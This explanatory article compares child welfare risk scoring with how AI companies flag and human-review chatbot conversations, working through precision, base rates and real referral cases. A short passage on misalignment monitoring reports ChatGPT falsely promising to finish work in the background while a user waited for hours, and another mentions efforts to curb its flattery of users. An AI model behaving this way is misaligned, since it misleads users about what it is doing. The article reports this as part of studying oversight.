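# What child welfare risk scoring teaches about flagging and human review of AI conversations

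## What is child welfare risk scoring, and why compare it with flagging AI conversations?

Child welfare risk scoring uses a statistical model to rank reports of child abuse or neglect, so that child protection agency staff can decide which families to investigate. These reports are allegations made to a child protection hotline. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together*, put the number of such calls in the United States at about four million a year, concerning a tenth of the country's children. Agencies do not have the staff to visit every family, so somebody has to either screen each report in, which means sending it for investigation, or screen it out, which means closing it without an investigation. Often that person has only minutes to decide, based on one caller's account and whatever is in the files.

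Companies that run AI chatbots have a similar problem. Their users hold far more conversations than any staff could read, and a few of those may point to a planned attack or a suicide. So companies use automated classifiers to flag conversations and have people review some of them. The reviewers' decisions can lead to a banned account, an alert to the user's family or a call to the police. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has such a review process. In both settings, a model picks out some cases and a person decides what happens next.

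Child welfare is a useful comparison because of the evidence available. Public agencies have used this arrangement since 2016, and researchers have studied it with randomized trials, natural experiments, transcripts of staff meetings and outside audits. Much of that work bears on whether people correct the machine's errors when they review its output, which matters just as much for AI conversations.

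Risk scoring is older than predictive models. About two thirds of US states use some version of Structured Decision Making, a risk checklist that caseworkers fill in by hand, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). A predictive risk model instead calculates a score from administrative records the agency already holds, using weights fitted to past cases. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, was the first to use one in child welfare decisions. By 2024, Los Angeles County and the Colorado counties of Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas had similar tools.

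### One report, from the call to the decision

Allegheny County, which has 1.2 million residents and includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) in August 2016. Suppose a teacher there calls the hotline about a pupil who keeps coming to school hungry and says nobody was home last night.

*Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024) explains that state staff place each report in one of two legal categories before any model is involved. (Vaithianathan led the team that built the AFST, and Putnam-Hornstein belonged to it.) Allegations of abuse or severe neglect fall under "child protective services", and the county must investigate all of them. Most neglect, truancy and parental drug use fall under "general protective services", where the county can choose whether to investigate.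 The teacher's call would probably fall in this second category. After the tool was introduced, about 18% of reports were in the mandatory category and 82% in the discretionary one, according to the department's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024). The software scores both kinds of report, but the score plays a part in the decision to investigate only for discretionary ones.

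A call screener takes down the details, checks the names against official records and adds anyone else who lives in the home. A typical report takes 30 to 60 minutes, according to the department's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). The office had 23 screener positions then, and as few as four people worked on a weekend evening. By 2024 it was making more than 80 screening decisions a day.

Much of the screener's work is reading. The county keeps a data warehouse that links a person's records across public services, including child welfare, the jail, juvenile probation and publicly funded mental health care. Screeners could open these records long before 2016, and the county expected them to, but it gave them little guidance on how to weigh what they found and had no way to check whether they had looked. *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*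 (2019), by the department's researchers, notes that a father's recent arrest might decide one case and play no part in the next.

The AFST replaces that uneven weighing with a fixed formula. The screener clicks a button, and the software pulls the linked records and computes a score. The second version went live in late 2018. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team started with 451 variables about the child, the family, the alleged perpetrator and the report, then fitted a LASSO regression, which pushes the weights of weak predictors to zero. This left 126 variables. Race is not among the inputs, though many of them correlate with it. A third version followed in July 2019.

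The formula predicts the chance that, if the county investigates, a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The county's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score more loosely, as the likelihood that a child will experience "harm". Removal is a proxy outcome, a recorded event that a model predicts in place of the harm.

The screener sees a score from 1 to 20 rather than a probability. Vaithianathan and colleagues sorted the predictions into twenty equal groups, so each score covers 5% of the scored records and 20 marks the highest predicted risk. Every child in the household gets a score, but the screener sees only the highest. If the hungry pupil scores 9 and an older brother scores 18, the screener sees 18. Some reports get no score because the county has no more than basic demographic data on anyone involved. In April 2017, this was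 true of about one in ten reports.

For most reports, the screener then sees the score on a colored scale, with no default decision. Under the rules the department described in 2024, if the score is 18 to 20 and there is a child under 16 in the household, the software shows "high-risk protocol" instead of the number and sets the decision to screen in. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, it shows "low-risk protocol" and defaults to screening out. The tool launched without a low-risk protocol, and the one added in 2018 applied only to scores below 11 with no child under 12.

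Scores of 18 to 20 make up 15% of the scored records, but the high-risk default applies to a larger share of reports because one child's score can place the whole family in the high-risk group. Vaithianathan and colleagues placed 24% of all reports in that group under version 2.

Even when there is a default, the screener makes a recommendation and the supervisor decides. To screen out a high-risk report, the supervisor must override the default and give reasons in writing, and the department reviews these overrides. For some reports, such as those where the allegation affects a child aged three or younger, staff visit the home before they decide whether to open a full investigation.

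Staff also have the call itself, which the formula mostly lacks. The first version of the AFST left out the current allegation because the department thought the model was best at predicting long-term risk and that screeners could judge the allegation without help. Screeners disagreed and asked for it to be included, and version 2 added the allegations as predictor fields. A field can record that the teacher alleged neglect, but only the people who handle the call learn how she described what the child said and how sure she sounded.

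If the supervisor screens the report in, it goes to an investigator in another office, who visits the family, talks to teachers and relatives, and has 60 days to finish. The investigator never sees the score, because the county wanted a high number to affect whether an investigation happens, not what the investigator concludes.

All of this depends on staff running the steps in order, and for a while they did not. In late 2017, screeners were short-staffed and had too many calls, so they began sorting reports by how serious they sounded before anyone ran the AFST. When reports in the "likely not serious" pile were scored a week or two later, some had high scores. Nobody was monitoring for this, and the department admits it was lucky to notice. It has since built tools to track how long each report waits for a score and a decision.

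### How the Colorado tools differ

Two Colorado tools matter here because researchers tested them in randomized trials. The Centre for Social Data Analytics at Auckland University of Technology, which helped develop Douglas County's tool, reports in *Douglas County Decision Aid* that the county began its trial in February 2019. Grimon and Mills ran the other trial from November 2020 to March 2022 in a county they do not name but the Allegheny department identifies as Larimer. Both tools use a scale of 1 to 20 and predict removal from home within two years, as Allegheny's does.

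Neither tool uses the current allegation. The Larimer score comes mainly from a family's past contact with child protection, and the Douglas score from child welfare and public benefits records. Grimon and Mills give two examples where a worker who simply followed the score would get it wrong. A child with no history may get a low score, but state law requires an investigation if the caller makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse. The agency should not investigate an allegation that does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect, even if the child has a long history and will probably score high. The workers' training covered examples like these.

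Colorado child welfare workers also decide by committee. In Larimer County, three or four teams of about five people meet each weekday morning to review new reports. Someone reads the allegation aloud, a team member (usually the supervisor) looks up the score, and the team talks until it reaches a unanimous decision. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) describes teams in Douglas County that look at the score later than in Larimer. They go through the family's history and then the new report, discuss the case, and reach a first assessment before they open the score and weigh it in their final decision.

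Neither county has a mandatory threshold, so no score sets a default or requires anyone to act. Managers in Larimer encouraged teams to consult the tool but did not require it. A team in Douglas County might have no score to consult, because the software ran once a day at the close of business and skipped reports that arrived after 5 pm.

The Colorado screens also show the predicted removal rate for each score, and that rate rises unevenly. In Larimer, it is below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. A score of 15 out of 20 therefore does not mean a 75% chance of removal, and slightly more than half of the children with the top score are predicted to stay at home.

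### The measures

Judging any such system takes a few standard measures, which are the same for families and for chatbot users. They are easiest to see in made-up numbers. Take 1,000 reports, and pretend that someone knows for certain which of them involve real harm. (In practice nobody does.)

| Risk score | Harm present | No harm | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| 11–17 | 15 | 335 | 350 |
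| 1–10 | 5 | 495 | 500 |
| **Total** | **50** | **950** | **1,000** |

The **base rate** is the share of all cases in which the harm is really present, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The **threshold** is the lowest score that gets a report flagged. Suppose the agency sets it at 18 and flags 150 reports.

**Sensitivity** is the share of real cases that the system flags. Here it flags 30 of 50, or 60%, and misses the other 20. The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 120 of 950, or about 13%. **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are real, 30 of 150, or 20%.

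People often confuse the last two. An agency with these numbers could truthfully report a false positive rate of 13% even though four out of five of its flags were wrong. The false positive rate is calculated over all harmless cases and precision over all flagged cases, so precision describes what a reviewer sees when working through a queue of flags.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the agency flags every report scoring 11 or higher, it misses only five real cases, so sensitivity rises to 90%. But the false positive rate rises to about 48%, precision drops to 9%, and reviewers must read 500 reports instead of 150.

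Another measure, the **AUC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen real case has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half by convention. The table gives 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one real case and one harmless one. The real case is in a higher band in 32,325 of them, and the two share a band in another 11,100, so the AUC is (32,325 + 5,550) / 47,500, or about 0.80. Random scoring would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

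Developers tend to quote AUC, which is useful for comparing two models on the same data. It doesn't measure precision, the share of flags that are real. If harmless cases became ten times as common, with the same spread of scores, AUC would stay the same but precision would fall sharply. In published figures for child welfare tools, the "real" cases are usually children whom a court removed from home, since that is the outcome the models predict.

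### The two systems side by side

The stages are similar enough to compare, but cases start differently and reviewers have different information. A child welfare case starts when someone is worried enough to call, while a classifier can flag a conversation that nobody complained about. A child welfare score is based largely on a family's past, and the reviewer also considers the new allegation, whereas an AI classifier and its reviewer may both be working from the same text.

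Allegheny County has spent heavily on the last stage, checking afterward whether the decision was right. The first version of the AFST cost $1,185,424, and about a third of that, $405,424, went to two outside evaluations. The department's leadership also reviews monthly quality reports on the tool's performance.

| Stage | Child welfare | AI conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Source of cases | Someone reports a family to a hotline | Software scans users' conversations |
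| Score | Rank from 1 to 20, mostly from past records; Allegheny's also uses the current allegation | Classifier's output on the text of a conversation |
| Reviewer | Call screener and supervisor in Allegheny; a team in the Colorado counties | People who review flagged conversations for the company |
| Action | Investigation, which can lead to services or court-ordered removal | Account ban, alert to family, or police referral |
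| Later check | Investigator who has not seen the score; a court, for removals; outside evaluations | The user's appeal, where the company allows one; police inquiries after a police referral |

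## How do AI companies flag and review conversations?

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the steps in the company's review process for ChatGPT but gives no figures for how many conversations reach each one.

### From flag to police referral

Detection starts with software that scans what users write and how they behave. Some of this software uses classifiers, which are models trained on labeled examples to estimate whether a text belongs in a category such as threats. OpenAI also uses reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in steps before answering. A company can give a reasoning model a written policy and ask whether a conversation breaks it. Hash matching compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal images, and a blocklist is a list of banned items, such as particular words or web addresses.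 Both find only what somebody has already listed, so companies rely on classifiers and reasoning models to catch threats worded in new ways.

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT had shown users some content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious the content was. The company was adjusting its thresholds in response.

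A trained reviewer then assesses the flagged conversation or account in context, reading the surrounding messages and looking for patterns in the user's earlier activity. If a user types "I'm going to kill him" after his brother dents the car, a classifier could reasonably flag the message. If the next message asks what a new bumper costs, the reviewer can dismiss the flag. If the user has spent three weeks asking about his brother's work schedule and how to buy a gun, the same sentence is more likely to be a real threat. OpenAI does not say whether the reviewer also sees a severity score, as a screener in Allegheny County does.

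The reviewer can dismiss the case or give it low priority, decide that the user broke the rules, or escalate it to colleagues for a more detailed review. OpenAI can close all the accounts of a user who breaks its rules on violence, and it tries to stop them from opening new ones. If the user appeals, staff look at the decision again. Appeals can correct a mistaken ban, such as one over a joke, but they don't catch real threats that a reviewer dismissed, because nobody appeals a dismissal.

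OpenAI investigates cases with signs of serious real-world harm more deeply, and staff assess the overall risk using "structured criteria". OpenAI does not spell out these criteria, whereas Allegheny County publishes the scores at which its defaults apply. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. A case can meet this standard even if the user has not named a target, a method and a date, because someone planning an attack may never type all of that into ChatGPT.

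Some newer measures may take effect before a person reviews the chat. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously hurting someone. If that happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not defined the warning signs it looks for, or said how many chats it has ended or accounts it has paused.

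Warning signs can also be spread over several conversations that each look harmless. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries" for this problem. A model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT uses them to respond more carefully in later chats. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In more than 4,000 internal evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

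The lower accuracy score matters because a wrong note could affect unrelated conversations. Child welfare scoring has a similar weakness, since a family's old records count toward the score on each new report. However, OpenAI describes the summaries as guidance for ChatGPT's replies and does not say that reviewers use them.

### How self-harm is treated differently

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. ChatGPT directs these users to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the United Kingdom.

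In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

OpenAI now lets parents link their account to their teen's. If its software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, the parents may get an email, text message or push notification. They cannot read the conversation, and OpenAI shares only what they need to keep the teen safe. In an October 2025 document on keeping users safe, OpenAI (2025) also mentioned emergency responders as possible recipients of this information.

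Constantin reports that since July 2026, parents with linked accounts also get an alert if OpenAI deactivates their teen's account over violence. OpenAI said in April 2026 that it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact, who would get a notification when the user might need support.

A mistaken message to a parent will usually do less damage than a mistaken police visit, except in a home where the parent is causing the distress. Child protection agencies exist partly for such homes, and an investigator who visits can speak to other people who know the child. OpenAI's reviewers have only the teen's account, and perhaps only part of it.

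### How many cases, and how many reviewers?

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not disclose how many conversations or users the cases came from, which countries were involved, how many led to arrests, or how the figure compared with earlier quarters. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether police referrals are rising or what share concerned real threats. OpenAI has promised its first Community Safety Report in early 2027.

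Other published counts help put the number in proportion. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page covers the first half of 2026.

| What OpenAI counts | Number | Period | Who starts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police referrals | More than 200 | July–September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Child exploitation tips | 126,597 | January–June 2026 | OpenAI |
| Government requests for content | 146 | January–June 2026 | Government agencies |
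| Government requests for other user data | 620 | January–June 2026 | Government agencies |
| Emergency government requests | 28 | January–June 2026 | Government agencies |

The child exploitation tips, about 700 a day, go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearinghouse. The law requires companies to pass on this material, and a match with a known illegal image mostly settles what it is. Threats can't be matched this way, so someone has to decide whether the user means it.

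Police can also ask OpenAI for user data. Under the company's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), US authorities normally need a warrant or its equivalent to get the content of a user's conversations, but the company may make an exception to prevent death or serious injury. OpenAI received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*.

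OpenAI also promises to notify users before it gives their data to a government that demands it, unless the law forbids notifying them or doing so would be dangerous or counterproductive. The promise does not cover cases where OpenAI itself decides to refer a user to the police.

Much less is known about the reviewers. In August 2025, OpenAI said a "small team" reviewed the conversations of users who were planning to harm others, and could ban accounts. It gave no headcount then or in its April 2026 statement. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up.

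If that is right, the quality of reviewers' judgment is only part of the problem. Even in Allegheny County, a staff shortage once left some reports waiting a week or two for a score. A backlog like that would be worse for OpenAI, because its test for a police referral is whether the danger is imminent, and even a correct judgment may come too late to help.

### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, a shooter attacked people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account months earlier. According to AInauten's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats*, the company's moderation tools had flagged chats describing gun violence, and staff then considered whether to tell the authorities.

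About a dozen people took part in that review, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu in *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (roughly, "The first person arrested after AI called the police", 2026). They concluded that the chats did not amount to a credible and imminent threat, so OpenAI did not contact Canadian police until after the shooting.

The victims' families, however, allege in lawsuits quoted by Mother Jones (2026) that OpenAI knew the shooter was planning the attack and consciously chose not to warn anyone after "a contentious internal debate". The disagreement is about what the chats showed. A dozen reviewers could defensibly have decided that violent descriptions fell short of a threat, but that decision would be harder to defend if the chats contained a plan for an attack.

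Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that OpenAI afterward strengthened its police referral rules, that its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly apologized, and that families filed seven lawsuits. The company's April 2026 statement that a user need not discuss target, means and timing seems to respond to this case, although OpenAI does not say that it does.

Some employees at the company had pushed for more police referrals, while others warned about privacy. AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) attributes accounts of this disagreement to a *Wall Street Journal* article of May 2, and adds that chatbot companies have no clear legal duty to report planned violence. Huxiu cites a legal analysis of the US Stored Communications Act, which allows but does not require a company to disclose user data to prevent a death or serious injury. Allegheny County has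 less freedom at this stage because state law requires it to investigate every allegation of abuse or severe neglect.

The case is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes that human review will correct the software's mistakes. The software flagged the account, and many people looked at it. They agreed that the user should be banned but not that the police should be told, and a ban doesn't stop someone who already has a gun. But the case is famous because of how it ended. Reviewers may have made the same decision, without any news coverage, about many users who never hurt anyone.

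In another lawsuit, a woman suing as Jane Doe says OpenAI flagged her stalker's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated it. She says a human safety team reviewed the account the next day and restored it, even though it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and chats naming people he was targeting. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that police later arrested the man, who faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. If Doe's allegations are accurate, human reviewers reversed a correct decision by the software.

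Doe also says she sent OpenAI a notice of abuse herself, and that the company called it "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action. Her notice is the nearest thing in these cases to a hotline call, because it came from someone who knew the user and could supply facts missing from the chats. Complaints may often go unanswered, judging by CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* of harmful content. (CCDH, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, is a campaign group.)

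### The Florida arrest

The other well-documented OpenAI case began with a breakup in March 2026. A 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida started writing to ChatGPT about his former girlfriend, and over about two months his messages turned into threats. According to Huxiu, which drew on the *Palm Beach Post* and other news coverage, he wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month. He described waiting with flowers in her gym's parking lot, then shooting her and himself if she refused to take him back. He also told ChatGPT that she did not know about the threats.

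OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, reviewers read them, and the company told the FBI. The FBI passed the records to the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office about six days before the arrest. Detectives there compared the chats with screenshots of texts he had sent the woman, found the same pattern of behavior in both, and concluded that the threat was credible. They arrested him on May 29.

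He spent two days in jail before posting $100,000 bail. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including stalking and making written threats to kill or injure. The judge withheld a formal felony conviction and gave him eight years of probation, the first two with an ankle monitor. He may not contact the woman or own a gun. His lawyer noted that he had no criminal record and had not actually had a gun.

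This was an easier decision than the one before Tumbler Ridge. The user had supplied a target, a deadline and a method, so OpenAI's reviewers had little to guess. The detectives did not have to rely on the reviewers' judgment, because the woman had kept his texts. The case is a good argument for a second check by people with different information, much as an Allegheny investigator visits a family without having seen the score. It is weaker evidence of how the reviewers would do with a vaguer threat and no texts.

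A case in Brazil raises the question of what companies should give the police. Rijo recounts that OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer who was accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI alerted the Brazilian government, and the authorities held the man for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not see what he was responding to or whether the chatbot had encouraged him.

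OpenAI links to news coverage of this case as evidence that its police referrals help disrupt violent plots. The referral may well have protected the boy, but guilt is still in dispute, so the arrest alone does not show that the reviewers were right.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also has automated monitoring and human reviewers and has called the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) draws on news coverage to describe two cases.

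On a Friday in August 2026, a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. The company banned him and notified San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man told a local news site that he had been joking, and as of September 4 the police had not arrested or charged him. Anthropic said its safeguards had worked as intended. Its staff had the awkward task of judging how seriously to take a threat against their own boss and colleagues.

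About six weeks later, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude early one morning that she would shoot up the county sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and a human review team read them because of their severity. The company then contacted law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge. The sheriff said the woman told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

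Brinsa objects that Anthropic's published policies describe what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, by what threshold, or what happens to flagged conversations that never reach the police. He does not argue that Anthropic should have kept quiet in either case. OpenAI has published an outline of its review stages, but neither company has published enough for an outsider to work out how its reviewers would handle a given conversation.

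### Other people and models that read chats

Two other practices can look like safety review. The first is rating chats to improve a model. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and critique the chatbot's replies. Part of their work is to make it less inclined to flatter users and agree with them. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, though it acknowledges that sensitive details sometimes get through. Anthropic told Cox's outlet, 404 Media, that it also uses human review to improve its models.

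Thousands of people do similar work training Google's AI, according to a *Guardian* investigation by Varsha Bansal quoted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). One of them, a technical writer from Texas, took a job as a "writing analyst" and found herself rating and moderating AI-generated content.

Raters grade the model's answers, whereas safety reviewers judge users and can take away their accounts. OpenAI could therefore have hundreds of contractors grading answers and still have too few safety reviewers to handle threats.

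The other practice uses AI models to look for misconduct by the chatbot. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI has reasoning models read past conversations from users whose settings allow it. The models look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then consider whether ChatGPT caused it. In one conversation, ChatGPT kept promising to finish work in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours.

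Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. Sheahan also compared the judges' ratings of a problem's severity, on a scale from 0 to 7, with those of human experts. More capable models came closer to the experts' ratings and were better at finding real problems without raising false alarms. However, the test set contained a larger share of problem cases than ordinary traffic does, so the results do not show what share of the judges' flags would be correct in everyday use.

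A search for the chatbot's mistakes can also turn up misuse by a user. One judge flagged a conversation because the user seemed distressed, but ChatGPT had helped write increasingly intense messages asking another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. Sheahan writes that if the user sent those messages to deceive someone, OpenAI would treat that as misuse and might act against the account.

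## How many flagged cases would be real?

The share of flagged cases that are real depends mostly on how rare the harm is. When the harm is very rare, even a very accurate classifier will raise mostly false alarms, because a small error rate across an enormous number of harmless cases produces more flags than the few real cases can.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares flagging these conversations, in a footnote, to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose the test is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. Among a million people, it flags 99 of the 100 who are sick and 9,999 of the 999,900 who are well. About 99% of the people it flags do not have the disease.

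### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives a formula for precision, the share of flags that are real. Call the number of cases N, the base rate b, the sensitivity s and the false positive rate f. There are N × b real cases, and the system flags s × N × b of them. There are N × (1 − b) harmless cases, and it flags f × N × (1 − b) of those. Precision is the number of real flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels out:

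precision = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

In the made-up table of 1,000 child welfare reports, the base rate was 5%, the sensitivity was 60% and the false positive rate was about 12.6%. The formula gives 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.12), or 20%, which matches the 30 real reports among the 150 flagged.

The same rule is often easier to use with odds. The odds that a flagged case is real equal the odds before the flag multiplied by s / f. If a classifier catches 90% of real cases and flags 0.1% of harmless ones, its flag multiplies the odds by 900. Such a flag is strong evidence, but if the odds started at one in a million, they are still below one in a thousand after the flag.

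### A billion conversations a week

OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the figures needed to calculate the precision of their flagging, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose people hold a billion conversations with a chatbot each week, and one in a million contains a credible plan of violence. The rate is a guess, but the volume is realistic, since ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (roughly, "ChatGPT passes 1.2 billion weekly users and 100 million paying ones").

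Suppose also that the classifier has the error rates above: it flags 90% of the real plans and 0.1% of harmless conversations. It would then flag 900 of the 1,000 real plans, along with 999,999 harmless conversations. Precision is therefore 0.09%, or about one real plan in every 1,100 flags.

A more sensitive classifier would barely improve precision. Even if it caught all 1,000 plans, precision would rise only to 0.1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise precision to 0.9%.

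Developers can sometimes reduce false alarms without missing more real cases. A classifier for child sexual abuse images that OpenAI released in November 2026 flagged 48% fewer images in early tests while catching the same number of abusive ones, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). Each flag was about twice as likely to be right. A similar improvement in the invented example would halve reviewers' work, but still only 0.17% of flags would be correct.

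A user's chance of being falsely flagged also grows with each conversation. Someone who starts five harmless conversations a week has 260 a year. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged, that person has a 23% chance of at least one false flag within the year. In practice, false flags would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as crime novelists.

Someone then has to review the flags. In the Douglas County meetings that Eiermann and colleagues studied, teams spent an average of 12.15 minutes on each report, ranging from 1 to 40 minutes. At that pace, reviewing a million flags a week would take about 203,000 hours, or about 5,100 people working full time. That assumes one reviewer per flag, whereas in Douglas County a whole team reviewed each report.

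Chat reviewers could dismiss many flags, such as the one about the dented car, faster than that. At one minute per flag, the work would take about 16,700 hours a week, or roughly 420 full-time reviewers.

### What a second stage adds

Suppose the reviewers escalate 80% of the real plans they see and 1% of the harmless conversations.

| Stage | Conversations | Real plans | Precision | Real plans lost so far |
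|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 1,000,899 | 900 | 0.09% | 100 |
| Escalated by reviewers | 10,720 | 720 | 6.7% | 280 |

Review cuts the number of flagged cases by a factor of about 93 and raises precision from 0.09% to 6.7%. However, the reviewers dismiss 180 real plans and never see the 100 that the classifier missed, so the company misses 28% of the real plans in total.

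Even after this review, about 14 of every 15 escalated conversations are harmless. To raise precision to 50%, a further check would have to multiply the odds that an escalated conversation is harmful by about 14.

For comparison, the 200 or more police referrals that Rijo describes come to about 15 a week. OpenAI's process must therefore start with far fewer flags than the invented one, or narrow them down much further. We can't tell from the count which it does, or how many real threats OpenAI discards while narrowing them down.

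The table's figures also depend on the classifier and the reviewers making errors independently, so that a harmless conversation the classifier wrongly flagged is no more likely than any other to be wrongly escalated by a reviewer. This is unlikely because both work from the same text. The harmless conversations that a classifier flags are the ones that look like threats, such as bitter jokes, thriller plots and rants about an ex-husband. A reviewer who would wrongly escalate 1% of ordinary chats might easily escalate 10% of these. Reviewers would then escalate 100,000 false alarms, and precision would be 0.7% instead of 6.7%.

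In the worst case, reviewers with a 1% false positive rate across all conversations could fail to remove any of the classifier's million false alarms. One percent of all harmless conversations is ten million, and those ten million could include every false alarm.

But overlapping mistakes reduce the total number of missed cases. Suppose the reviewers would miss 200 of the 1,000 real plans if they read everything, and those 200 include all 100 that the classifier missed. They would then dismiss only 100 of the 900 plans they see, and the classifier and reviewers together would miss 20% of the real plans rather than 28%.

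A 1% error rate may be optimistic. When OpenAI asked mental health clinicians whether ChatGPT's responses in difficult conversations were desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If each question had a right answer, at least one clinician was wrong whenever two disagreed. Even at 77% agreement, they disagreed 23% of the time, so their average error rate was at least half that, or 11.5%. They judged the chatbot's replies rather than the user's intentions, but intentions are hardly easier to judge from a chat.

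Reviewers are most useful when they have information the classifier doesn't use. In Larimer County, staff hear the current allegation, which the tool does not use. A chat reviewer might get a similar advantage from a user's earlier conversations, if the classifier hasn't already used them.

### Why child welfare has a head start

Child welfare tools score only families that someone has reported, and the caller has usually seen the child. In Larimer County, three quarters of reports come from people legally required to report suspected abuse, such as school staff, police officers and medical workers, according to Grimon and Mills. Callers make mistakes, but nearly all harmless families go unreported, so the tool never scores them.

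During the trial there, the agency removed 2% of the reported children from their homes. That is 20,000 times the base rate in the chat example. At a base rate of 2%, the same invented chat classifier would have a precision of 95%.

Real child welfare tools are much less accurate than that imaginary classifier. Even at Larimer's top score of 20, the predicted chance of removal is only 48%. In Douglas County, it was 35% when Eiermann and colleagues collected their data, so about two thirds of the top-scoring children there would stay at home. These are not all false alarms, because a child who stays at home may still have been abused or need help. But an agency that treated a score of 20 as a forecast of removal would be wrong at least half the time, even though callers had already done much of the filtering.

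AI companies could get some of the same help from complaints. If one in 100 complaints about users concerned a real plan of violence, the invented classifier would be right about 90% of the time when it flagged the chats of a user named in a complaint. This is a good reason to take notices like Jane Doe's seriously.

### Why a good AUC can go with poor precision

Grimon and Mills report an AUC of 0.76 for the Larimer tool, slightly above the 0.72 they cite for Allegheny County's. Tools with the same AUC can have very different precision, because AUC does not depend on the base rate.

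A simplified model shows the size of the effect. Suppose the scores of real and harmless cases each follow a bell curve of the same width. An AUC of 0.76 then means that real cases score about one standard deviation higher on average. If the agency sets its threshold so that it flags 5% of harmless cases, it catches about 26% of real ones. Precision then depends on the base rate:

| Base rate | Precision at an AUC of 0.76 |
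|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 37% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0005% |

A company could raise the threshold to bring the false positive rate down to 0.1%, but a model like this would then miss about 98% of the real cases.

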